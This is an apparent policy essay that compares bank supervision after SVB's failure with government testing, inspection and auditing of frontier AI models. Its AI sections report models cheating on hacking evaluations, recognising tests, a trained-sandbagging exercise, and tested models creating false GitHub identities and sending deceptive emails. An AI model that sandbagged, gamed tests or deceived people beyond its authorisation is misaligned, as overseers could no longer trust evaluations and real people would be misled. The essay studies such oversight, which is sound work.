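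A second interim report gave the staff more credit, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure*. Supervisors had taken substantial action, but it did not solve the problem because the Fed's board in Washington and the regional Reserve Banks shared responsibility. Four people had held the top supervisory post or done its work. Three thought the post came with executive authority over supervision, and one thought the regions shared that authority.

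Both accounts come from interested parties. Barr, who led the 2023 review, was in charge of supervision when the bank failed, and the Fed's own staff did the work quickly. Starling worked for Bowman, a critic of the earlier review, and the Fed has not published its full report. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, describes the first part as mainly an assessment of three earlier government reviews. Quarles's departure doesn't settle the question either, because a cautious culture can outlast the person who encouraged it. But both reviews found that supervisors knew enough to act well before the bank collapsed.

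Deadlines might have helped with this part of the problem, though more examiners would not have helped much. A rule could impose restrictions automatically if a company misses a deadline for fixing a serious problem, unless a named official gives written reasons for waiting. American law already restricts banks automatically when their capital falls too low. Silicon Valley Bank did not trigger those restrictions because its reported capital left out most of the losses on its bonds. An automatic rule for AI would have the same weakness if it depended on a poor capability test.

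### Examiners who defer to the bank

Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator serves the interests of the firms it oversees or comes to see things as they do. After the 2008 financial crisis, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why its supervisors had missed so much. Many of the roughly two dozen people Beim interviewed for his 2009 report described a culture in which examiners deferred to bankers, avoided disagreeing with their superiors and softened their findings until everyone could accept them. One senior supervisor reported seeing colleagues begin to adopt the outlook of the bank they supervised within three weeks.

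Two years later the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, to examine Goldman Sachs from inside the bank. Segarra concluded that Goldman had no company-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. She later said her superiors had pressed her to change the finding. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and in 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts.

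In one recording, a senior official called a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady", but the officials questioned Goldman about it only gently. Afterwards, one of them worried that tougher questions might discourage Goldman from volunteering such information in future. An examiner who relies on a company's goodwill for information has a reason to be polite, even without being corrupt or lazy.

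The New York Fed denied dismissing Segarra for her findings, and Goldman said it did have a policy. A court rejected her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whose account was true. The extracts prove what people said in a few meetings, but not how common such deference was. Beim's earlier interviews, which involved many more people, make it more likely that the problem was widespread.

Capture can prevent examiners from learning about a problem as well as from acting on it, because examiners who trust a bank's managers may never open the records that would reveal it. An agency can reduce this risk by moving examiners between companies and having officials who never meet the managers review the findings. However, an examiner who moves to a new bank needs months to learn how it works, and perhaps longer at an AI company.

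### Changes to supervision in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve published its operating principles for supervisors for the first time. The principles direct staff to focus on material financial risks and require banks to fix them early. According to a summary by Starling, Bowman argues that too many findings had concerned gaps in policy documents or committee attendance, which rarely predict bank failure. The Fed is now reviewing all its open findings on banks' safety and soundness.

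FindKnowDo's *FRB Highlights Broad Reforms to Bank Oversight* reports that the banking agencies have also proposed replacing subjective judgments in CAMELS, which has changed little since 1979, with more objective measures. This would make ratings more consistent, which the American rotation study suggests is needed. But the management score is meant to catch problems that don't yet appear in a bank's financial figures, and objective measures may miss these.

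The Fed is also reducing its supervision staff in Washington by about 30%. It will group bank supervision into five regions, each under one leader, as Berry (2026) reports in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*. That could fix the confusion over who decides. Examination teams must now send their leaders a monthly report on any matter where they were unsure whether to act, which makes it harder for a junior examiner's doubts to go unreported.

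Bowman is right that 31 findings did not prevent Silicon Valley Bank's failure. But fewer findings will be an improvement only if supervisors enforce the ones that remain. A smaller staff will also have less time to discover risks that nobody has thought of yet. In September, as a new law required, the agencies raised the size limit for banks that can qualify for an examination every 18 months instead of every 12. The limit went from $3 billion in assets to $6 billion, and the ratings of banks that move to the longer cycle will have more time to go out of date.

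### Should banks see the test models?

The Fed used to publish its stress scenario and an outline of its models, but not enough for a bank to calculate its own result. Banks thought this unfair. For a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, a change of one percentage point in the buffer raises or lowers required capital by $10 billion, and the bank could not check the calculation behind the change. Trade groups sued in December 2024. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that Bowman agreed with much of their case and complained of unreasonable changes from year to year and the lack of any meaningful appeal.

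In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models and invite comments on them. It approved the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026. The public can now comment each year on the scenarios and on major changes to the models. From 2028 a bank's buffer will depend on the average of its last two results. According to 鲍's Chinese report on the vote, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, the Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements without much affecting their overall level.

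Barr, who remains on the Fed's board, cast the vote against. He had warned in Barr (2025), *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, that banks would game the published models and that the test would offer "illusory comfort". Suppose two equally risky kinds of loan would each lose 6% in a recession, but the Fed's model predicts only 4% for one of them. A bank that knows this can move $100 billion from the other kind into that one, which cuts its predicted losses by $2 billion without changing its real risk. If the Fed keeps the model secret, the bank doesn't know which way to move the money.

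Real models contain many such assumptions. In the 2026 test, the Fed assumed that banks could sell certain complex securities within three months instead of 12. A specialist quoted by GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, thought this was a bit aggressive. If an assumption like this is too generous, a bank that can read it has a reason to buy more of those securities. The counterargument is that publication also lets outside experts find the mistake and tell the Fed.

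Barr also worried that models would stop changing, because every major revision would need public comment. He saw the freeze on buffers as an early example, and objected in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (Barr, 2026) that requirements would stay at outdated levels when the Fed could have used the new test. Averaging also slows the response to new risks. If a bank's result rises from 3% to 5% in a year, its buffer rises only to 4%.

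A better compromise would be to publish the method and the standard for passing, keep some details secret until after the test, and change those details every year. A bank that thought its result was wrong could appeal to independent experts with access to everything.

The case for keeping tests secret is stronger in AI than in banking. A bank has to buy and sell assets to game a stress test, but an AI company that knows the questions can train its model to answer them, or to get them wrong if it wants the model to look harmless. The American government already keeps some AI benchmarks classified. As in banking, the company still needs a way to appeal a result that delays its product.

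### An examiner inside an AI company

Resident examiners would be most useful for finding out which internal models exist. They could see the schedule of training runs, test results and the internal messages in which staff react to a surprising result. There are so few frontier companies that a government could afford a small team at each. In a horizontal review, examiners could ask all of the companies how much computing time they allow a model in a hacking test, and would quickly learn which company's testing is weakest.

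Bank examiners have an advantage that these teams would lack. Banks follow common accounting rules, so a loan that is 90 days overdue means much the same at one bank as at another. AI companies have no common rules for measuring what a model can do, and one company's "low" risk of a cyberattack may be another's "moderate". Until the companies share a standard, examiners will spend much of their time working out what a result means.

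But common rules are not enough on their own. The auditor KPMG approved the accounts of Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank shortly before all three failed in 2023, according to *This Industry Is a Joke* (2025), a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Under the rules, Silicon Valley Bank could value many of its bonds at what it had paid for them, and so report capital that looked healthy.

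Supervisors can also close a bank. The FDIC then takes it over, pays the insured depositors and sells what is left. Officials rarely do this, but the possibility makes bankers take a private warning seriously. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw an AI model from the market, but no public body has a comparable routine for taking control of an AI company and keeping its models secure. A company might dispute an examiner's finding for months.

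Banks accept this supervision partly because they need a charter to do business and benefit from deposit insurance and emergency loans from the central bank. AI companies need no charter and get no such insurance, but a legislature could still give examiners a right of entry or make access a condition of large government contracts. Either way, the legislature should decide in advance who must act on a serious finding and by when, because discovering a dangerous model does little good if officials are still discussing it a year later.

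## Tests that governments run on the models themselves

An AI company's model may have capabilities that its staff never tested for, and officials can discover those only by testing the model themselves. The company's files are therefore less helpful to them than a borrower's accounts are to a bank examiner judging a loan.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and took its present name, CAISSI, in the autumn of 2026. It did most of its published work as CAISI. No law requires a company to give either body a model.

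### How a test works

One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with access to one part of the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps to take over the rest. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, though this figure is not from a timed attempt. The estimate gives officials a rough idea of how much skilled work the model could replace.

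The testers and the company first have to agree on which version of the model to test. Developers save copies, called checkpoints, as they train a model, and a later checkpoint may be much more capable than an earlier one.

Governments also have to decide whether to test a model with its safeguards on. A released model normally refuses to attack a network, or a separate filter blocks the request. A test with the safeguards on measures what an ordinary user could get from the model, while a test without them also shows what someone could get by bypassing the safeguards or stealing the model. CAISI said in May 2026 that developers frequently give it models with safeguards reduced or removed.

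Testers can send their tasks to the company's servers or run the model on computers they control. CAISI could run DeepSeek V4 Pro itself because the model's Chinese developer had published its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to CAISI (2026), the testers repeated one of DeepSeek's own tests and reproduced its result, which showed that they had set the model up correctly. A company that hosts a test on its servers could in principle read the questions. CAISI's agreements with American developers therefore allow for testing in classified facilities.

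To elicit the model's capabilities, the testers next connect it to software that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. They limit how many tokens it may use (100 million per attempt in The Last Ones). They usually let it make several attempts, since the same model may succeed once and fail the next time. Finally, they count the steps it completed and read the transcripts to see how.

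Simpler tests measure single skills. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI sorts its own challenges into four levels of difficulty.

### What recent tests found

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported further improvement on capture-the-flag challenges and much greater improvement on multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The table combines the two sets of results.

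| Model | Tested | Average steps, out of 32 | Complete takeovers in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | by April | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 22 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable US models | by July | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks, the institute reported. By July, four publicly released American models and Kimi K3 had completed The Last Ones, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

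Kimi K3 did much worse on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The model is told about a flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. The best American models gained full control in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Kimi K3 seems able to get through a weakly defended network but not to build the most difficult attacks.

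The Last Ones is easier than a real break-in in some ways. It has no human defenders, it does not penalise actions that would set off an alarm, and its designers made sure that a route to full control exists. A takeover in the simulation therefore doesn't prove that the model could take over a well-defended company.

#### Comparing models on one scale

CAISI combines many tests into a single score, using a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has a capability score and each task a difficulty score, and the chance of success depends on the gap between them:

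chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − capability)/400)).

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of success by ten, so GPT-5.5 should have a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

DeepSeek had reported results that put its model level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The two disagreed mainly because they used different tests. On a public set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and Claude scored 60%. CAISI had committed to its tests before it saw any results, while DeepSeek could choose which results to publish.

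CAISI also has an interest in the outcome. The president's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese models and to assess the state of international competition, as CAISI noted in an earlier report on DeepSeek. Testing by a second government is a useful check. CAISI (2026) rated the hacking skills of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the best closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

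Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and remove its safeguards, so a dangerous skill that testers find in a closed American model may be freely available within about half a year. Officials who test the closed model early can use that time to get vulnerable software repaired.

### Why a test can miss a capability

Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so AISI expected it to do better with more. CAISI allowed DeepSeek's model only about 1 million tokens, by its own weighted count, for each capture-the-flag challenge. Those challenges are shorter, but AISI's experiments with larger budgets suggest that the limit caused some failures. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on one popular programming test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because prompts, software and token budgets differ.

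An attacker may not face the same limit. At DeepSeek's published prices, 100 million tokens cost at most $348, which an ordinary criminal could afford.

A small number of attempts can also mislead. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of failing ten attempts in a row, which might lead testers to conclude that it can't do the task. But someone who made 22 attempts with the same model would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, if the failures didn't alert the target.

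The time available determines how much officials can test. AISI and CAISI published preliminary results on Kimi K3 a week after its release. They had tested it on only one set of exploit tasks and one simulated network, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model. CAISI took 22 days to finish its assessment of GLM-5.2, which covered general capabilities, hacking skills and safeguards. A month is therefore enough for a standard set of tests, but probably not for designing new ones when a model does something unexpected.

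Results also go out of date as the developer keeps training. A month after its first test, AISI tried a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). That rise could be luck, since two identical models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. No model had solved it before, including the earlier version of Mythos (The Decoder, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*).

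Some errors push the score up instead. AISI found that models had cheated in every one of its hacking evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut through the test may get credit for a break-in it could not perform. Testers have to read the transcripts to catch this. A single attempt can run to millions of words, so AISI has built software to help them.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 samples, some from tests and some from ordinary use. Shown one of each, the best model would have picked out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Anthropic reported the same year that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had mentioned a possible test in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of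 automated checks. The true recognition rate could be higher, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Realistic tests are harder for models to recognise. In an AISI study of whether four models would sabotage safety research, the models could not reliably tell the test from real use, according to a summary by Nexairi Mentis. Capability tests are hard to disguise as real use, because few real jobs involve retrieving a hidden piece of text from a vulnerable program. The testing environment can also contain clues. When AISI placed an AI agent in a sealed-off part of its research platform, the agent worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of its staff and some of its recent research.

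A model that recognises a test makes the result unreliable only if it sandbags, meaning that it deliberately performs below its ability. In an AISI exercise, one team trained some models to sandbag and another tried to identify them using ten methods. The second team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from ones that were simply weak. Further training on the task was the most dependable way to recover the hidden ability, but testers who can only send the model questions cannot do this.

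This exercise shows that sandbagging would be hard to detect, not that models on the market do it. To guard against it, officials can compare their results with the company's internal ones, look for a model that does well on hard tasks but badly on easier ones, and ask for enough access to train the model further. If they can do none of these, they should treat a low score as weak evidence that the model lacks the capability.

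### When a test reaches real people

In July 2026, models that AISI was testing took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software there. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards.

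AISI disclosed the incident and changed its procedures, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). AISI is adding network controls and monitoring that can catch such behaviour as it happens.

Both choices that led to the incident also made the test more informative. A hacker would have the internet and would try to avoid the safeguards, so a test that leaves out either condition is safer but may understate what the model can do. Testers can copy useful parts of the internet into a closed network, but this takes money and skilled staff, so a government that wants accurate tests of dangerous models has to pay for containment as well as testing.

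### American access by agreement

In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US government test their models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, bringing the number of developers to five. The two earlier agreements continued in updated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. By then, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Specialists from other agencies could take part in the testing.

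Britain has similar arrangements. Its government has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere that include commitments to work with AISI, and AISI has a research partnership with Google DeepMind. Microsoft signed agreements with both countries in May. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* argues that good testing needs the company's own operating experience as well as government expertise.

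Anthropic chose to discuss Mythos Preview's hacking skills with American officials and then to limit access to selected partners. It had no federal duty to report the model after President Trump revoked the earlier reporting order, so officials depended on the company's goodwill. A less willing company could have used such a model internally without telling the federal government.

Observers disagree about how far Mythos Preview exceeded its rivals. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts how sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on several hacking tests and that its release caused no disaster. The absence of a disaster is weak evidence, because GPT-5.5 had safeguards and defenders had some warning. AISI's published figures at least gave both sides evidence besides Anthropic's own account.

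#### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), turned this cooperation into a programme and gave the intelligence agencies a leading role. It directs several departments to develop a classified benchmark for models' hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models".

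Developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run power grids or banks. The order requires protection for trade secrets and states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence.

The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model would not qualify by being unusually good at helping someone design a pathogen.

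The 30-day review period is also counted back from release. Mythos Preview was used internally for six weeks before its announcement, so a full review would have started about 12 days in. For GPT-4 the gap was six months, so testers would not have examined the model for the first five. They would not see a model that a company never intended to share unless the company volunteered it.

#### The export controls on Anthropic

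Later that month, the government placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls effectively took the models off the market until the company had worked with officials to strengthen their security, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI then worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google announced on 21 July that it had given officials early access to a model specialised in cybersecurity.

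The order's promise of no compulsory licence therefore gives companies limited reassurance. It stops officials from reading a licensing power into the order, but not from using their powers under other laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic will affect companies' compliance.

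A company may cooperate with government testing because it fears that officials will otherwise block its product. Or it may withhold its strongest model because a high score could also lead officials to block it. Officials could reduce the incentive to withhold a model by stating in advance which findings would lead to restrictions and what a company could do to have those restrictions lifted.

### The unpublished framework

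On 4 August, officials showed the new testing framework to a group of large AI companies at the White House. The administration said it would not publish the framework. The public knows about its contents mainly through people who attended the meeting or spoke to attendees.

According to Nolan's sources, the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but it does not clearly define either condition. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch. Officials from several agencies will review it in a secure facility that logs all access. Axios reported that the company's employees would have limited access to the model during the review, an unusual restriction.

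An early checkpoint can be weaker than the product, so testing a nearly finished model gives a better measure of what the product can do. But by then the company may have used the model internally for months, and will have a launch date it wants to keep. Officials could ask for a short test when internal use begins and a fuller one before release.

The framework also appears to exclude models with published weights. Smaller developers worry that customers will prefer models that look government-approved. The exclusion has less effect on what the government can learn, since CAISI can download and test these models without permission, though only after their public release.

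Critics with opposing views on regulation objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that favours stricter rules, argued that rules do not work if only the companies know what they are. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours lighter regulation, argued that an arbitrary licensing system was developing in secret.

CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The Office of the National Cyber Director nevertheless declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

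The government has good reason to classify the benchmark's questions, because a developer could train a model on them. That reason doesn't apply to the definition of a covered model or the steps of the review, which a company can't use to cheat. Without them, a developer that wasn't at the August meeting can't tell whether the framework applies to it.

### Who may read the results

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 9 June that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results for frontier models. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked for the decision to be reconsidered. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's involvement but argued that publishing results helps outside researchers and alerts American businesses to insecure Chinese models.

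CAISI kept publishing some work, although an Associated Press story in November said it had stopped. NIST, CAISI's parent standards institute, lists reports published after the June order on three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. It also lists guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft on how to measure the help that AI gives people with a task. It lists no new reports devoted to American models, which appear only as a comparison for the Chinese ones.

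Americans therefore learn more about some American models from the British government than from their own. AISI published its results on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

Secrecy keeps criminals from getting usable attacks, and spies and rivals from getting companies' secrets. But outsiders who can't see how government testers reached a conclusion can't point out mistakes, such as setting the token limit too low or mistaking a shortcut for a break-in.

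AISI's reports suggest that a government can safely publish a lot about its tests. They give the size of the simulated network, the number of steps, the token limit and the success rate, but don't explain how to carry out the attack. CAISI could do the same for American models after their release. For unreleased models, it could show the full report to a few outside experts with security clearance and publish a summary later.

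#### Keeping the evidence safe

The Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating sensitive information about models and cyber threats in federal systems could attract malicious actors. A thief who broke into one testing facility might find several companies' secrets, a list of unpatched software flaws and a copy of a model without its safeguards. The order adds to this concentration by creating a clearinghouse where the government and companies share newly discovered flaws.

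Testers can reduce the risk by deleting a model after the review, storing different companies' results separately and reporting each flaw to the people who can repair it as soon as they confirm it. However, deleting the model would prevent them from repeating a test when a better method appears, so the company could keep a sealed copy of the exact version they tested, which it would have to produce on request.

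### Who should do the testing

Under the order, the NSA's director sets the threshold and also decides which models pass it. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this leaves nobody with the expertise to catch the agency's errors. Liu would give the assessment to federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and technical staff and do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

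This would separate the assessor from the companies, but not fully from the government, because the defence department sponsors several of these centres and they might hesitate to contradict it. It would also take time from a short review. It would help most if the centre reported its findings in writing before the NSA announced a decision, so that any disagreement was on record. The intelligence agencies' printed dissents on Soviet missiles served the same purpose.

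Skilled testers are hard to find because the people who best know how to elicit a frontier model's capabilities have mostly worked for the companies that build such models. AISI recruited early leaders from Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. In the United States, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, became CAISI's director in April 2026 and was reportedly forced out after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

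A tester who used to work for an AI developer may own shares in the company, whose value depends on the test result, or may hope to return there. Refusing to hire such people would leave the government with testers who miss capabilities. A better rule would require them to sell their shares and bar them for some years from testing their former employer's models. With five developers under agreement, someone from one company could still test models from the other four.

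Money also limits hiring. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. If each specialist cost $500,000 a year, the whole budget would pay for 20 people and leave nothing for computing power. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more funding.

#### Control from the White House

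In October, the administration planned to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

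Supporters of the informal reporting to the White House, which the Associated Press described in November, think it could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. A finding is also more useful if it quickly reaches someone who can act on it. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry. It could also press for harsher findings, since an administration in a dispute with a company might welcome a test that made the company's model look dangerous.

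The centre could send its findings to the White House without letting the White House edit them. Career staff would sign each technical report, and the same version would go to the relevant committees of Congress. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill called the FRONTIER Act, wants to go further and place oversight in a civilian agency that the public can question.

### Europe's power to demand a model

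Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to test it. The Commission can use these powers when a company's documents are not enough or to investigate a systemic risk. It does not need the company's agreement, and it can fine a company that refuses.

A company could obey such a demand unhelpfully by providing the model through a slow connection, leaving the safeguards on and offering no advice about the tools that bring out the model's best performance. The Commission would need enough expertise to specify the version, the safeguards, the number of tokens and the right to train the model further. American testers often get some of this voluntarily, because companies want a good relationship with their own government or fear what it might do otherwise.

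The European power is also weakest before a model's release, when voluntary access is most valuable. CAISI has tested unreleased models, but a company can argue that the Act does not yet apply to a model it has not put on the market. In August the Commission formally requested information, but not access to models. Its first demand for access will probably be easier to defend if it concerns a model already on sale in Europe, because the Commission could then compare its findings with the company's own test results.

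## Outside auditors and inspection that protects secrets

Where a government lacks the staff or the legal power to test a model, an outside auditor may be able to. The company usually pays the auditor, who therefore has a reason to keep the company happy. Economists studied this conflict of interest in an experiment on polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, measuring its effect and testing a way to reduce it.

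### Auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 of these plants for two years. According to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, 233 plants joined a new system, while the other 240 kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

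Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors could also earn a bonus for accuracy.

The old system had largely failed. Its auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but Duflo and colleagues found that 59% did. The auditors therefore missed at least 52 of every 59 plants over the limit. Their readings also tended to fall just below the limit. Poor instruments would have produced errors in both directions, so many auditors had probably written down whatever figure would let the plant pass.

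The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest fall that came mostly from the dirtiest plants. The legal limits were the same for both groups, so the plants were probably responding to the greater chance that the regulator would learn how much they really polluted.

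The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecks together, so they can't say how much each contributed. The fixed fee was also higher than plants typically paid, which made it easier for auditors to do the work properly. The bonus started a year later, so its effect is easier to isolate, but by then the auditors had had a year to learn how the rechecks worked. The study rules out that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors, because some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one.

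The changes probably work best together. Random assignment and central payment reduce an auditor's gain from a false report, because the plant can't reward leniency with next year's contract. Rechecks raise the chance of detection. 3ie reports that Gujarat's regulator responded to the findings by changing its rules to make audits independent.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (which the White House now lists as SpaceX) signed an accord with President Trump that resembles Gujarat's old system. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

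On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines. The table is based on Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company agreed to do | Due |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to check that models are safe | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for its safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
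| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. The auditor has to be independent, but the accord doesn't define the word, so a company could hire a firm that depends on it for most of its income. The accord doesn't guarantee the auditor access to any particular model, file or employee. Each company will settle access in its contract with the auditor.

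The auditor's task is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. This wording would let an auditor confirm that a company ran all its planned hacking tests without checking whether the model had enough tokens to succeed. It would also let a stricter auditor argue that monitoring works only if it finds the capabilities that exist, and run new tests to check.

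The AI auditor's findings go to the board committee, and the accord gives the government no right to see the report. In Gujarat, by contrast, even the bad auditors reported to the regulator. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building a separate system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. That system would tell officials about incidents, but not about dangerous capabilities that had yet to cause one.

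The companies have no date for finishing an audit and face no penalty for missing a deadline. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls must cover. Trump calls the accord "morally binding" but seems to doubt that outsiders can do much. He told reporters it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

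*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force's 120 days began on 15 October, so it has until about mid-February to work out how the government should handle AI. The task force could propose a version of the Gujarat system. The companies would pay into a fund, and a public body would choose each auditor at random from an approved list and have a second auditor repeat some of the tests. The government would receive the full report in confidence.

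Few organisations can test a frontier model well, and a company might reasonably object to an auditor that also works for a rival, so it would need a right to reject candidates with a conflict of interest. Results are also harder to recheck than measurements of a chimney's emissions, which should be similar from one laboratory to another. Two honest teams can get quite different results from the same model because one of them elicits its capabilities better, so a second auditor would have to repeat the first one's method exactly before trying its own.

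### How much auditors can see

An audit of an AI company can range from a few days of asking a model questions to a year of work inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and co-authors, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to make clear how much confidence to place in an audit.

Level 1 resembles the outside testing that companies already arrange. Auditors have limited time and access, and they rely a good deal on what the company tells them. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information and examine the organisation as well as its models. Levels 3 and 4 require auditors to detect deliberate deception by the company, and level 4 would be reliable enough to support a treaty between rival governments. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a general baseline and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The accord doesn't commit its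 signatories to any level.

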